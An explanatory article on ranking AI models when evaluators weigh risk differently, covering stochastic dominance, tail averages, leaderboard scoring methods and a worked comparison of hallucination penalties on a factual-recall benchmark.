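# Ranking AI models when evaluators disagree about how much risk matters

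## Why can two evaluators rank the same models differently from the same results?

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers, and a leaderboard is a list of models sorted by some summary of those scores. Companies, laboratories and public bodies consult leaderboards when they choose a model. Choosing a summary involves a judgement about risk, because evaluators must decide how far good results on most tasks make up for bad results on a few. Evaluators who decide this differently can agree on every score and still prefer different models. Economists faced the same problem when comparing investments. They addressed it with stochastic dominance, which ranks one option above another only when everyone in a stated class of decision-makers would do so, and leaves the remaining pairs unranked. Machine learning researchers have since applied the method to AI models.

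Take four imaginary models, A to D, and five kinds of task that come up equally often. A grader scores each model from 0 to 100 on each kind:

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Mean | Worst fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 80 | 72 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 60 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 66 | 50 |
| C | 40 | 60 | 70 | 90 | 90 | 70 | 40 |
| D | 20 | 80 | 90 | 90 | 100 | 76 | 20 |

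An evaluator who goes by the mean ranks the models D, A, C, B, while one who goes by the worst fifth of tasks ranks them A, B, C, D, so D falls from first to last. Both evaluators have read the results correctly. A marketing team that already discards bad drafts has good reason to choose D. If Task 1 is a question about drug doses, a hospital has good reason to choose A and to treat D's 100 on Task 5 as irrelevant.

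### Describing performance and attitude

Both evaluators start from the same score distributions, which give how often each model obtains each score over a population of tasks. Model A, for example, scores 60 a fifth of the time, 70 two-fifths of the time and 80 two-fifths of the time. The cumulative distribution F(x) is the probability of a score of x or less, so a lower value at a given score is better. At x = 50, F(x) is 0 for A and 1/5 for each of the other models. At x = 80, it is 1 for A and B, 3/5 for C and 2/5 for D. The quantile at p is the lowest score x for which F(x) is at least p. The median, which is the quantile at p = 1/2, is 90 for D and 70 for A, B and C, so it does not show that the worst scores of A, B and C range from 60 down to 40.

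Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, compare models by these curves and also by the tail average, the mean outcome over the worst fraction p of cases, which finance knows as conditional value at risk (CVaR). To compute it, take the area under the quantile curve from 0 to p and divide by p. For the four models this gives:

| Worst share of tasks | A | B | C | D |
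|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| 2/5 | 65 | 55 | 50 | 50 |
| 3/5 | 66.7 | 60 | 56.7 | 63.3 |
| 4/5 | 70 | 62.5 | 65 | 70 |
| All | 72 | 66 | 70 | 76 |

D ties with A at four-fifths and leads only beyond that. Choosing p is therefore one way to express a risk attitude, meaning how heavily an evaluator weighs bad outcomes against good ones of equal size.

More generally, a utility function u gives the value an evaluator attaches to each score, and the evaluator ranks models by their average utility over tasks. If u is a straight line, an extra point is worth the same anywhere on the scale, and the evaluator is risk-neutral. If u is concave, a point gained at the bottom of the scale is worth at least as much as one gained at the top, and the evaluator is risk-averse. Nitsure and colleagues call any evaluator with an increasing, concave utility function risk-averse. A risk-seeking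 evaluator's utility function curves the other way.

Suppose an evaluator regards 50 as a pass mark and values a score at

u(x) = x − k·max(0, 50 − x),

where k, which is zero or more, sets the extra penalty for each point below the mark. Models A and B never fall below 50, so they are worth 72 and 66 whatever k is. Model D falls 30 points short on a fifth of tasks, which costs it 30k/5 = 6k on average and leaves it worth 76 − 6k. The preference between D and A reverses where 76 − 6k = 72, that is, at k = 2/3. This is their switching point. An evaluator for whom a point below the pass mark matters less than one and two-thirds times as much as a point above it should take D, and an evaluator for whom it matters more should take A.

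Other pairs also have switching points. Model C is worth 70 − 2k, so D falls behind C at k = 3/2 and behind B at k = 5/3, and C falls behind B at k = 2. Beyond k = 2 the order is A, B, C, D, the same as the order by the worst fifth. An evaluator with k = 1 ranks the models A, D, C, B, which matches neither ranking in the opening example. The switching point of 2/3 between A and D also depends on the pass mark. Lowering the pass mark from 50 to 30 reduces D's shortfall to 10 points and raises the switching point to k = 2.

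### What a leaderboard's single number assumes

The simplest leaderboards sort models by mean score. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) formalizes this by defining each model's true mean as its expected score over the population of tasks. The published order comes from sorting the sample estimates of those means. This method assumes a risk-neutral evaluator, which is k = 0 in the example. Model D trails A by 40 points on Task 1 but leads by 60 points in total on the other tasks, so a risk-neutral evaluator ranks D above A.

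With pass-or-fail scoring, each task gets a 0 or a 1, so the mean describes the whole distribution of scores. Any evaluator who prefers passing to failing, however cautious, will therefore rank a model that passes 80% of tasks above one that passes 70%. But whoever wrote the grading rule has already made a judgement about risk by deciding which mistakes count as failures and that all failures are equally bad.

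Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* shows that an average that looks risk-neutral can include tests that penalize some failures severely. The firm's Intelligence Index (version 5.0.1) is a weighted average of four categories at 25% each. In its office-automation test, a model that breaks any guardrail (a condition that is true at the start and must stay true) gets zero for the task, no matter how many objectives it completed. One of the coding tests gives zero for failing a single blocking check. Readers can't tell from the headline score alone which tests in the index have such rules. Outside the index, the firm scores a data-analysis test by "pass^5", which credits a task only if all five attempts succeed.

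Averaging also needs scores in comparable units. *HELM Lite* (2023), a Stanford benchmark, mixed exam accuracy with translation quality. Liang, Mai and colleagues thought it dubious to average such different metrics, so they reported the mean win rate, which is the fraction of times a model scores better than another model, averaged across the test scenarios. A later leaderboard from the same centre, Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), reports mean scores. Counting a tie as half a win, the mean win rates in the example are 77% for D, 50% for A, 47% for C and 27% for B, the same order as the means. If D's score on Task 1 fell from 20 to 0, its mean would drop to 72, level with A's, but its win rate would stay at 77% because D was already last on that task. An evaluator who ranks by win rate is risk-neutral about a model's place among the others and ignores how far apart the scores are. Nitsure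 and colleagues caution against the measure because it ignores how a model fails.

A model's mean win rate also depends on the full set of models being compared, as Liang and colleagues point out. In the example, removing B, the weakest model by this measure, lowers A's win rate to 35% but C's only to 40%, so C now ranks above A even though neither model has changed.

Leaderboards built on human votes compare pairs of answers. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, shows people two anonymous answers and asks which is better. According to its *FAQ*, Arena uses the votes to compute Bradley–Terry ratings. The Bradley–Terry model gives each AI model a single strength β and sets the probability that a beats b at 1/(1 + e^−(β_a − β_b)). Arena-style leaderboards rescale these strengths to resemble Elo ratings in chess. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports that a model with a 100-point lead on that scale is expected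 to win 64% of the votes against the other model, and *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) gives odds of about 10 to 1 for a 400-point lead. If voters always chose the higher-scoring answer, D would beat A in 80% of votes, which corresponds to a lead of about 240 points. On Task 1, where D scores 20 and A scores 60, D would lose exactly as many votes as if it had scored 59.

When every pair of models meets equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks them in order of win rate. The two orders tend to stay close in practice, and *DashArena* (2026), a benchmark of data dashboards, got the same order of eight models from both. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which counting wins places the majority's first choice second. Two voters rank agent P above Q above R, and three rank R above P above Q. R beats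 each rival by three votes to two, but P, which nobody puts last, gets the higher Elo rating because it wins seven of the fifteen pairwise comparisons and R wins six. Ratings of this kind therefore build in a judgement about how much being first or last should matter, rather than simply favouring erratic models. Few leaderboard readers would recognise that the ratings contain such a judgement.

Votes also lose information about cases where both models fail. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) lets voters mark two computer games as "both bad" but counts the vote as half a win for each side, while *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* excludes such votes from its analysis. Neither rule penalizes two models for failing badly on the same request. Assigning each model a single strength is also a strong assumption. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive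 votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, whereas their results against other models imply 60.3%.

### Disagreements that resemble disagreement about risk

Evaluators can also disagree about which tasks matter, and their choices may then look just like caution. Suppose Task 1 makes up a share q of an evaluator's work and the other tasks divide the rest equally. A averages 75 on the other tasks and D averages 90, so their overall means are equal when 60q + 75(1 − q) = 20q + 90(1 − q), which gives q = 3/11. A risk-neutral evaluator should therefore choose A if they expect Task 1 to make up more than about 27% of their work. Real rankings also vary by task. GPT-4 topped *HELM Lite* overall in 2023, but other models beat it at answering questions about stories and at medical exam questions. In August 2026 Arena wrote that "a single, performance-only agentic leaderboard is no longer sufficient",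 since users bring different kinds of task and face different costs.

Evaluators can also rank models differently because they weight metrics differently. Artificial Analysis gives 10% of its index to accuracy on a test of factual knowledge and 5% to avoiding hallucination on the same test. An evaluator who swapped those weights might reorder the models without being any more averse to risk. The definition of a metric can matter as much as its weight. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in October the site replaced a score for how quickly an agent recovers from command-line errors with a score for how rarely it makes them. The old score gave no credit to a model that made no errors, and many models changed position when it was replaced.

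Finally, people disagree about facts, such as whether D scores 20 on a fifth of tasks or only on a tenth, or whether a vote reflects the quality of an answer. Arena found in 2026 that voters in one new stream of comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and it corrected the ratings. Its default view had already been adjusting for people's preference for long and heavily formatted answers since May 2025. Better measurement can settle these disputes but not the value of k, because two evaluators who knew every score exactly could still choose different values without either being wrong.

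### Total and partial orders

Every summary described so far produces a total order, in which one of any two models ranks above the other or they tie, because numbers can always be ordered this way. Arena gives each model a unique rank, without ties, along with a "rank spread" from the best to the worst rank compatible with all the models' confidence intervals. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. The spread narrows as votes accumulate. A pair of models is unresolved when there are too few data to tell whether one dominates the other. Models A and D are instead incomparable. Their scores are known exactly, so more data would change nothing, and evaluators with full information and admissible attitudes would still disagree about which ranks higher.

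A partial order is a ranking that may leave some pairs of models unranked. The simplest one for the example ranks one model above another only if the evaluator who goes by the mean and the evaluator who goes by the worst fifth both do. They agree that A beats B and C, but disagree about B against C and about D against each of the others, so the partial order ranks two of the six pairs.

Adding a third, risk-seeking evaluator, who values a score at its square, also overturns the verdict on A and C, because C averages 5,260 on that scale and A averages 5,240. A still beats B, by 5,240 to 4,460. Which comparisons evaluators agree on depends on who is included, so a ranking meant for people who may weigh a disaster quite differently cannot rest on a sample of three. It has to identify the comparisons that hold across a whole class of evaluators who disagree about risk.

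## When is one model better for every reasonable risk attitude?

One model first-order dominates another when it is at least as good for every evaluator whose utility never falls as the score rises. This is the broadest useful class of evaluators, and it includes both cautious and risk-seeking ones. One model second-order dominates another when it is at least as good for every evaluator in this class who is not risk-seeking. Evaluators in this narrower class agree about more pairs of models.

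Levy's survey *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility* (1992) traces uses of the idea back to 1932 but dates its real development to 1969 and 1970. Hadar and Russell's *Rules for ordering uncertain prospects* (1969) and a paper by Hanoch and Levy from the same year studied second-order dominance between options whose means may differ. In 1970, Rothschild and Stiglitz explained what it means for one option to be riskier than another with the same mean.

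### First-order dominance

The cumulative distribution F_X(t) is the probability that model X scores t or less. X first-order dominates Y when F_X(t) ≤ F_Y(t) at every score t, and the dominance is strict if the inequality is strict at some t. Equivalently, X's quantile is at least as high as Y's at every p, because the quantile curve is the cumulative curve with its axes swapped. When tasks are equally common, we can check this by sorting each model's scores from worst to best and comparing them rank by rank. A's sorted scores are 60, 70, 70, 80, 80 and B's are 50, 60, 70, 70, 80, so A first-order dominates B.

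To see why this condition amounts to agreement among all the evaluators in the class, start with one who cares only whether a score exceeds a threshold t. This evaluator gives a utility of 1 to scores above t and 0 to the rest, so a model's average utility is 1 − F(t), its chance of clearing the threshold. If F_X(t) ≤ F_Y(t) at every t, no threshold evaluator prefers Y. Other increasing utility functions are sums of such steps: as the score climbs past t, utility grows at the rate u′(t), and u(x) is the total of this growth up to x, plus a constant. Averaging over tasks and subtracting gives

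E[u(X)] − E[u(Y)] = ∫ u′(t) [F_Y(t) − F_X(t)] dt.

Lecture notes from Princeton University derive the same formula by integrating by parts. The slope u′ is never negative, and under first-order dominance neither is the bracketed term, so the difference in average utility can't be negative. For A and B, the bracketed term is 1/5 between 50 and 80 and zero elsewhere, so the difference is (u(80) − u(50))/5. A's scores are B's with one 50 raised to 80, a change that evaluators can value differently but none can consider a loss.

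The converse has a shorter proof, given in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Stochastic Dominance*. If F_X(t) is above F_Y(t) at some t, the evaluator with a threshold at t prefers Y. Less extreme evaluators can also rule out dominance, as A and C show. A never scores above 80, while C scores 90 on two-fifths of tasks. An evaluator who values each point above 80 at more than one and a half times a point below it will prefer C, so A does not first-order dominate C. A marketing team that discards every draft scoring 80 or less could sensibly have this preference, because it gets usable work from C and none from A.

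First-order dominance is hard to satisfy, and among the six pairs only A over B satisfies it. It requires the mean and every quantile to favour the same model, so if any two of them disagree, neither model dominates. *Comparing Two Samples Through Stochastic Dominance* (Arza, Ceberio and colleagues, 2022) constructs an example with two algorithms whose results are errors, so lower is better. One algorithm's errors cluster around 0.211. The other's cluster around 0.219 but fall to about 0.049 in 7.5% of runs. The first has the lower median and the second has the lower mean, so neither dominates.

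### Second-order dominance

Second-order dominance replaces the chance of missing a target with the expected size of the miss. Let S_X(t) be the area under F_X up to t. This area equals the average of max(0, t − X), the number of points by which model X falls short of t, with zero counted whenever it reaches the target. X second-order dominates Y when S_X(t) ≤ S_Y(t) for every t. The evaluator who subtracted k for every point below a pass mark of 50 was using this curve at a single target. Dominance uses all of them:

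| Average shortfall below | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 18 | 28 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 6 | 14 | 24 | 34 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 20 | 30 |
| D | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 16 | 24 |

The curves are straight between neighbouring scores and A has no shortfall below 60, so checking these targets is enough to compare A with the other models. Model A second-order dominates both B and C. It has a smaller shortfall than D up to a target of 80 but a larger one at 90, so neither A nor D dominates the other.

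The link to utility works as before, with a different building block. Take an evaluator who values every point up to a cap t and has no use for points beyond it, so that u(x) = min(x, t). A model's average utility is then t − S(t), and the model with the smaller shortfall wins. On a scale that ends at b, every increasing concave utility function is a blend of such capped functions, and integrating by parts a second time shows the weights:

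E[u(X)] − E[u(Y)] = u′(b) [S_Y(b) − S_X(b)] + ∫ (−u″(t)) [S_Y(t) − S_X(t)] dt.

Because S(b) is b minus the mean, the first term is the difference in means multiplied by the utility function's slope at the top of the scale. The second term adds up the differences in shortfall, weighted by how sharply the utility function bends at each score. An increasing function has u′(b) ≥ 0 and a concave one has −u″(t) ≥ 0, so second-order dominance makes every part of the sum non-negative. If S_X(t) is larger than S_Y(t) at some t, an evaluator whose utility is capped at t prefers Y. Evaluators with different caps can disagree about A and D. With a cap of 80, A is worth 72 and D is worth 68, but with a cap of 90, A is still worth 72 and D is worth 74. The preference reverses at a cap of about 86.7.

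Second-order dominance can also be described in terms of tail averages. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (2002), in *Dual Stochastic Dominance and Related Mean-Risk Models*, proved that X second-order dominates Y exactly when the area under X's quantile curve from 0 to p is at least as large as Y's for every p. Dividing this area by p gives the tail average, so X's tail average must be at least as high as Y's at every level, from the worst 1% of tasks to all of them. The proof uses the fact that the area up to p is the maximum of p·t − S(t) over t, where S(t) is the shortfall at target t. For A and p = 2/5, the maximum is at t = 70 and equals 28 − 2 = 26, and dividing 26 by 2/5 gives A's tail average of 65. If X's shortfall is no larger than Y's at every target, then p·t − S(t) is at least as large for X at every t, and so is its maximum. The same operation recovers the shortfalls from the areas,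 so the converse also holds.

With five equally common tasks, the check reduces to adding up the sorted scores from the worst upwards:

| Running total over the worst | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 130 | 200 | 280 | 360 |
| B | 50 | 110 | 180 | 250 | 330 |
| C | 40 | 100 | 170 | 260 | 350 |
| D | 20 | 100 | 190 | 280 | 380 |

A's total is never below C's, even though C's two best scores are higher than A's. Choosing A over C gains 30 points once, between 40 and 70, and loses 10 points twice, between 80 and 90. Anyone who values a point at the top of the scale no more than one lower down must therefore prefer A.

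The first column holds the worst score and the last is five times the mean, so a dominating model can't be lower in either. D has the highest mean, so no model can dominate it, but it also has the lowest worst score, so it can't dominate any other model. A dominates both B and C. Neither B nor C dominates the other, because B has the higher total in the first three columns and C in the last two. The undominated set is therefore {A, D}. An evaluator who is not risk-seeking can drop B and C without deciding anything else about risk. The marketing team can safely drop only B.

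### Spreading scores apart

For models with equal means, Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, proved that three definitions of "Y is riskier than X" are equivalent: (1) every risk-averse evaluator prefers X to Y; (2) Y has the same distribution as X plus noise that averages zero whatever X's value; and (3) a series of moves, each pushing probability outwards without changing the mean, turns X's distribution into Y's or brings it as close as desired. Abe (2024), in *On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk*, gives a simple recipe for finding these moves when the number of outcomes is finite.

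Changing A into C step by step shows how this works, although C's mean is lower, so one step has to be an outright loss. A's scores are 60, 70, 70, 80, 80. Lowering the worst score by 10 and raising one of the 80s by 10, then doing the same with the other 80, gives 40, 70, 70, 90, 90, with the mean still at 72. Taking 10 points off one of the 70s then gives C. No risk-averse evaluator would prefer the result of any of these steps, so every such evaluator must rank A at least as high as C. Some texts, including the notes from MIT and Princeton, define second-order dominance only for equal means, which would leave A and C unranked.

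Rothschild and Stiglitz also pointed out that when neither of two equal-mean options dominates the other, there are always two risk-averse evaluators who rank them in opposite ways. The argument with capped utility functions gives the same result when the means differ. In practice, though, evaluators may all rank the two options the same way. If D's worst score rose from 20 to 59, D would beat A by 10 or 20 points at every rank except the lowest, where it would trail by one point. D would still not dominate A, because an evaluator who looks only at the worst score would prefer A. Almost dominance excludes evaluators of this kind.

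### Pass-or-fail grades and the choice of scale

With pass-or-fail scores, the model with the higher pass rate always first-order dominates, so checking for dominance adds information only when grades distinguish between failures. Suppose one model fails 10% of its tasks and another fails 25%. Under pass-or-fail grading, every evaluator prefers the first model. Now suppose a grader gives 100 for a pass, 50 for a harmless failure and 0 for a harmful one, and that all the first model's failures are harmful while all the second's are harmless. Neither model dominates the other, because the first has the higher mean (90 against 87.5) but the lower worst score (0 against 50).

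The scale of the scores also matters, but only for second-order dominance. Applying an increasing function to every score preserves their order, and so preserves first-order dominance. Second-order dominance compares sums of scores, so stretching the top of the scale can eliminate it. If the grader squared every score and divided by 100, A would have 36, 49, 49, 64, 64 and C would have 16, 36, 49, 81, 81. A's total would be 262 and C's 263, so A would no longer dominate C. Compressing the top of the scale preserves second-order dominance, because an increasing concave function of another increasing concave function is also concave.

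"Not risk-seeking" is therefore meaningful only relative to a scale. A second-order claim is safest when scores are measured in a natural unit, such as money saved or minutes of work. When scores are a grader's marks out of 100, the claim also requires that no evaluator values an increase from 80 to 90 more than one from 40 to 50. That seems a fair assumption for a hospital, but not for a marketing team that throws away everything below 80.

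### Which tasks a model fails

Both orders depend only on how often each score occurs. In the opening table, A scores at least as high as B on each of the five tasks, which is stronger than first-order dominance. If we swap B's results on Tasks 1 and 5, B scores 80 on Task 1 and 50 on Task 5. Its distribution stays the same, so A still first-order dominates it, but B is now 20 points better on Task 1. If that task is the question about drug doses, the hospital may well prefer B.

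The hospital rejects the premise that tasks are interchangeable, which breaks no rule of rational choice. In *Risk-Aversion Concepts in Expected- and Non-Expected-Utility Models*, Cohen (1995) lists that premise as the axiom that a decision-maker is indifferent between any two options with the same probability distribution. She notes that most models of choice under risk require this axiom, often implicitly. Evaluators who care about particular tasks can weight the tasks to match their workload, or compare the models separately within each kind of task. Task-by-task dominance needs neither adjustment, because it implies first-order dominance under every weighting of the tasks.

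### Subtracting a penalty for risk

A simpler way to allow for risk is to subtract a penalty, usually the standard deviation, from the mean. But this can rank a model below one that it dominates. For example, if one model scores 60 on all five tasks and another scores 60 on four and 100 on the fifth, the second is never worse, so it first-order dominates. Its mean is 68 and its standard deviation is 16, which leaves 52 after subtraction. The first model's scores don't vary, so it stays at 60 and ranks higher. This happens because the standard deviation rises with unusually high scores as well as unusually low ones.

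When two models have the same mean, a model that second-order dominates the other has a lower variance, and so a lower standard deviation, but it's possible to have the lower variance without dominating. In an example from the Princeton notes, one lottery pays 0, 2, 4 or 6 with equal chances and another pays 0.1, 3 or 5.9 with equal chances. Both average 3, and the first has the lower variance, 5 against 5.6. Someone who gets 2 units of utility from each unit of payoff up to 3, and 1 from each unit above that, still prefers the second lottery, which has an expected utility of 5.033 against 5 for the first.

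Penalizing only the results below the mean solves most of the problem. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (1997), in *From Stochastic Dominance to Mean-Risk Models*, studied the absolute semideviation, which is the average of max(0, mean − score). They proved that if X second-order dominates Y, then the mean minus the semideviation is at least as high for X as for Y. This also holds if the semideviation is multiplied by any weight between 0 and 1, but it isn't guaranteed above 1. In the example above, the better model has a semideviation of 6.4, so it scores 61.6 and correctly beats 60. Doubling the penalty would lower its score to 55.2 and wrongly rank it below the other model. The weight limit is also 1 for the standard semideviation, which is the square root of the average squared shortfall below the mean.

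Nitsure and colleagues applied these results to language models and listed which risk penalties are consistent with second-order dominance. The absolute semideviation and penalties built on the tail average at any level are consistent with it, but the standard deviation is not. Quantiles are always consistent with first-order dominance but can contradict second-order dominance. For example, A's quantile at p = 4/5 is 80 and C's is 90, although A second-order dominates C.

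Some evidence supports using the standard deviation. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński proved that it is consistent with second-order dominance for symmetric distributions if its weight is no more than 1, and for other distributions if the weight is small enough. The limit depends on how many standard deviations the best scores lie above the mean, so the risk of contradicting dominance should be greatest on hard benchmarks, where most AI models' scores are low and a few are very high. They also recount Porter and Gaumnitz's comparison of more than 900 stock portfolios, which gave some support to the view that mean–variance analysis and dominance make similar choices in practice. The main difference was that mean–variance analysis kept some portfolios with low means and low variances that dominance eliminated.

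A safe penalty still puts all the models in a single order, so the ranking doesn't show which pairs are incomparable. Subtracting the full semideviation gives scores of 68.8 for A, 64.8 for D, 62 for C and 61.6 for B. A ranks above B and C, as dominance requires, but its lead over D depends on the penalty's weight. D comes first when the weight is below one-half.

### Evaluators who do not maximize expected utility

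The equivalence theorems assume that evaluators average utility over tasks using the true probabilities. Many people don't choose that way, and some philosophers and economists deny that rationality requires it. The main alternative is rank-dependent utility, which Quiggin proposed in 1982. An evaluator of this kind has a utility function u and also a function f that transforms probabilities. It rises from f(0) = 0 to f(1) = 1, and the value of a model is

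V(X) = u(a) + ∫ u′(t) f(1 − F_X(t)) dt,

where a is the bottom of the scale. The term 1 − F_X(t) is the chance of beating t, and the evaluator treats it as if it were f(1 − F_X(t)). With f(p) = p this is ordinary expected utility. Yaari (1987), in *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk*, developed the opposite special case, in which u is a straight line and all the caution lies in f. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility has the same form, and she defends it as a rational way to choose.

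All these theories respect first-order dominance. If, for every t, X is at least as likely as Y to exceed t, then applying f to these probabilities can't reverse any of the comparisons, so V(X) is at least V(Y).

Second-order dominance requires a further condition on f. Chateauneuf, Cohen and Meilijson (2004), in *Four notions of mean preserving increase in risk, risk attitudes and applications*, credit Chew, Karni and Safra with the result that f must be convex for evaluators with concave utility functions to always prefer the less spread-out option. A convex f puts the largest weight on the worst rank and less on each rank above it. With f(p) = p² and a straight-line u, the weights on the five sorted scores are 0.36, 0.28, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.04. The values are 68 for A, 62.4 for D, 60.4 for B and 59.6 for C, so A again ranks above B and C. This had to happen because the weighted average equals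 0.08 times the sum of the first four running totals plus 0.04 times the fifth, and A's totals are never below B's or C's.

Deriving second-order dominance doesn't require expected utility. *Yaari dual theory without the completeness axiom* drops the requirement that an evaluator can compare every pair of options, keeps Yaari's other axioms, and derives second-order dominance and several related orders from them.

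Some evaluators whom most people would call risk-averse still reject second-order dominance. Cohen distinguishes weak risk aversion, which means always preferring a gamble's mean for certain to the gamble itself, from strong risk aversion, which means disliking every spread that keeps the mean the same. The two are equivalent under expected utility but not under rank-dependent utility. There, an evaluator with a concave utility function is weakly risk-averse if f(p) never exceeds p, but strongly risk-averse only if f is convex.

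Cohen illustrates the gap with a gamble that loses 2 million with probability 1 in 1,000, wins 2 million with the same probability, and otherwise nearly always loses or wins 1,000. A second gamble doubles the chances of the two extreme outcomes and pays exactly zero the rest of the time. The second is a spread of the first, so every risk-averse person who maximizes expected utility must reject it. Cohen thinks many weakly risk-averse people would take it, because it removes the ordinary fluctuation in more than 95% of cases. A deployer might also accept a slightly higher chance of disaster to get a model that is otherwise completely predictable. Such a deployer can rely on a first-order result but not on a second-order one.

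## How does the ranking change when a wrong answer costs more than no answer?

A model can answer a factual question correctly, answer it wrongly or admit that it doesn't know. The share of questions it gets right, c, and the share it gets wrong, w, describe its whole score distribution, because it declines the rest. A single number also describes the evaluator's risk attitude, so anyone can check for dominance using published results and simple arithmetic.

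### Two shares and one price

Suppose evaluators agree that a correct answer is better than no answer and that a wrong answer is no better than no answer. Let c be a model's probability of answering correctly and w its probability of answering wrongly, which is the worst outcome. The model then does no better than declining with probability 1 − c. Model X first-order dominates model Y exactly when both w and 1 − c are at least as low for X as for Y, which means w_X ≤ w_Y and c_X ≥ c_Y.

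Shifting or stretching a utility function doesn't change how it ranks models, so we can fix a correct answer at 1 and a declined one at 0. A wrong answer is then worth −λ, where λ is zero or more, and the model is worth c − λw on average. An evaluator with λ = 0 doesn't mind errors, while for one with λ = 4 a single error cancels four correct answers. If X is both right more often and wrong more often than Y, the two are worth the same at

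λ* = (c_X − c_Y) / (w_X − w_Y).

This is their switching point. Evaluators with a lower λ should take X, and those with a higher λ should take Y.

The four imaginary models fit this scheme if a grader counts scores of 80 or more as correct, scores below 50 as wrong and anything between as declined. A is right on 2/5 of tasks and B on 1/5, and neither is ever wrong. C is right on 2/5 and wrong on 1/5, and D is right on 4/5 and wrong on 1/5. D and A swap ranks at λ* = (4/5 − 2/5)/(1/5) = 2. A now first-order dominates C, unlike on the full scale, because C's 90s and A's 80s both count as correct.

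Second-order dominance needs a scale. If the three outcomes sit at 1, 0 and −1, a concave utility function must lose at least as much on the step from 0 down to −1 as it gains on the step from 0 up to 1. The risk-averse evaluators are therefore those with λ ≥ 1. For them a model's value can be written as

c − λw = (c − w) − (λ − 1)w.

Suppose evaluators give a model one point for a correct answer and zero for no answer, and deduct λ points for a wrong answer. If c is the share of questions answered correctly and w the share answered wrongly, the model's average score is c − λw. Model X scores at least as high as model Y for every λ ≥ 1 exactly when X's score at λ = 1, which is c − w, is no lower than Y's and its error share w is no higher.

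The results don't require a spacing of 1, 0 and −1, though. Placing a wrong answer at −2 would change the condition for being risk-averse to λ ≥ 2, and placing it at −1/4 would change it to λ ≥ 1/4. Because the meaning of "risk-averse" depends on the chosen spacing, an evaluator is better off stating a range of λ directly.

### Penalties as confidence thresholds

Most people would find it easier to state a confidence threshold than a value of λ, and each can be calculated from the other. If a model has probability p of being right, answering has an expected score of p − λ(1 − p) and declining scores 0, so answering is better when p exceeds the threshold t = λ/(1 + λ). Equivalently, λ = t/(1 − t). Someone who wants an answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right has λ = 1. A threshold of 75% corresponds to λ = 3, and one of 90% to λ = 9.

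In OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proposed writing this threshold into the test. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and would state the penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. They argued that most widely used benchmarks give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know" (λ = 0), so a model can only gain by guessing, and developers who train for such benchmarks train models to guess. They wanted established benchmarks to adopt the change because a few separate hallucination tests would not outweigh the many that reward guessing.

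Converting the switching point λ* to a threshold in the same way gives (c_X − c_Y) divided by the sum of (c_X − c_Y) and (w_X − w_Y), which is the net share of X's extra answers that are right. If X answers 20 more questions per hundred than Y, with 8 more right and 12 more wrong, only an evaluator with a threshold below 40% should prefer X.

### Five models on AA-Omniscience

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced a test in *AA-Omniscience* that measures both factual recall and whether models recognise the gaps in their knowledge. The current version asks 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions not answered correctly. The share of all questions answered wrongly is therefore w = rate × (1 − c), where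 c is the share answered correctly. Partly correct answers have their own grade, a fourth one, but count as declined questions in the calculation.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answers 58% of questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 11% of the rest. Gemini 4 Argon answers 48% correctly and gives wrong answers to 4% of the rest. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gives wrong answers to 50% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, and its net score (c − w, the percentage of all questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly) is 48. These two figures imply an accuracy of about 65.3%. Claude Fable 5.2 has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, which imply that it answers 12% of all questions wrongly.

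OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a rate of 59%, and only Fable is more accurate, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Its accuracy is therefore between Opus's 65.3% and 77%, the lowest of the three Fable results at the top of the accuracy table. In the table below, effort is the setting that controls how much a model reasons before answering.

| Model and effort | Correct (c) | Hallucination rate | Wrong (w) | Declined or partial |
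|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, max | 79% | 57% | 12% | 9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, max | 65–77% | 59% | 14–20% | 9–14% |
| Opus 5.5, max | 65.3% | 50% | 17.3% | 17.3% |
| Carbon, high | 58% | 11% | 4.6% | 37.4% |
| Argon, high | 48% | 4% | 2.1% | 49.9% |

Comparing every pair gives:

| Pair | Better at λ = 0 | Switching point λ* | As a threshold | At least as good for every λ ≥ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
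| Fable, Astra | Fable | none | none | Fable |
| Fable, Opus | Fable | none | none | Fable |
| Fable, Carbon | Fable | 2.8 | 74% | neither |
| Fable, Argon | Fable | 3.1 | 76% | neither |
| Astra, Opus | Astra | depends on Astra's accuracy | – | depends on Astra's accuracy |
| Astra, Carbon | Astra | 0.5 to 2.1 | 32–68% | Carbon, if Astra's accuracy is below about 71% |
| Astra, Argon | Astra | 0.9 to 2.5 | 49–72% | Argon, if Astra's accuracy is below about 66% |
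| Opus, Carbon | Opus | 0.6 | 37% | Carbon |
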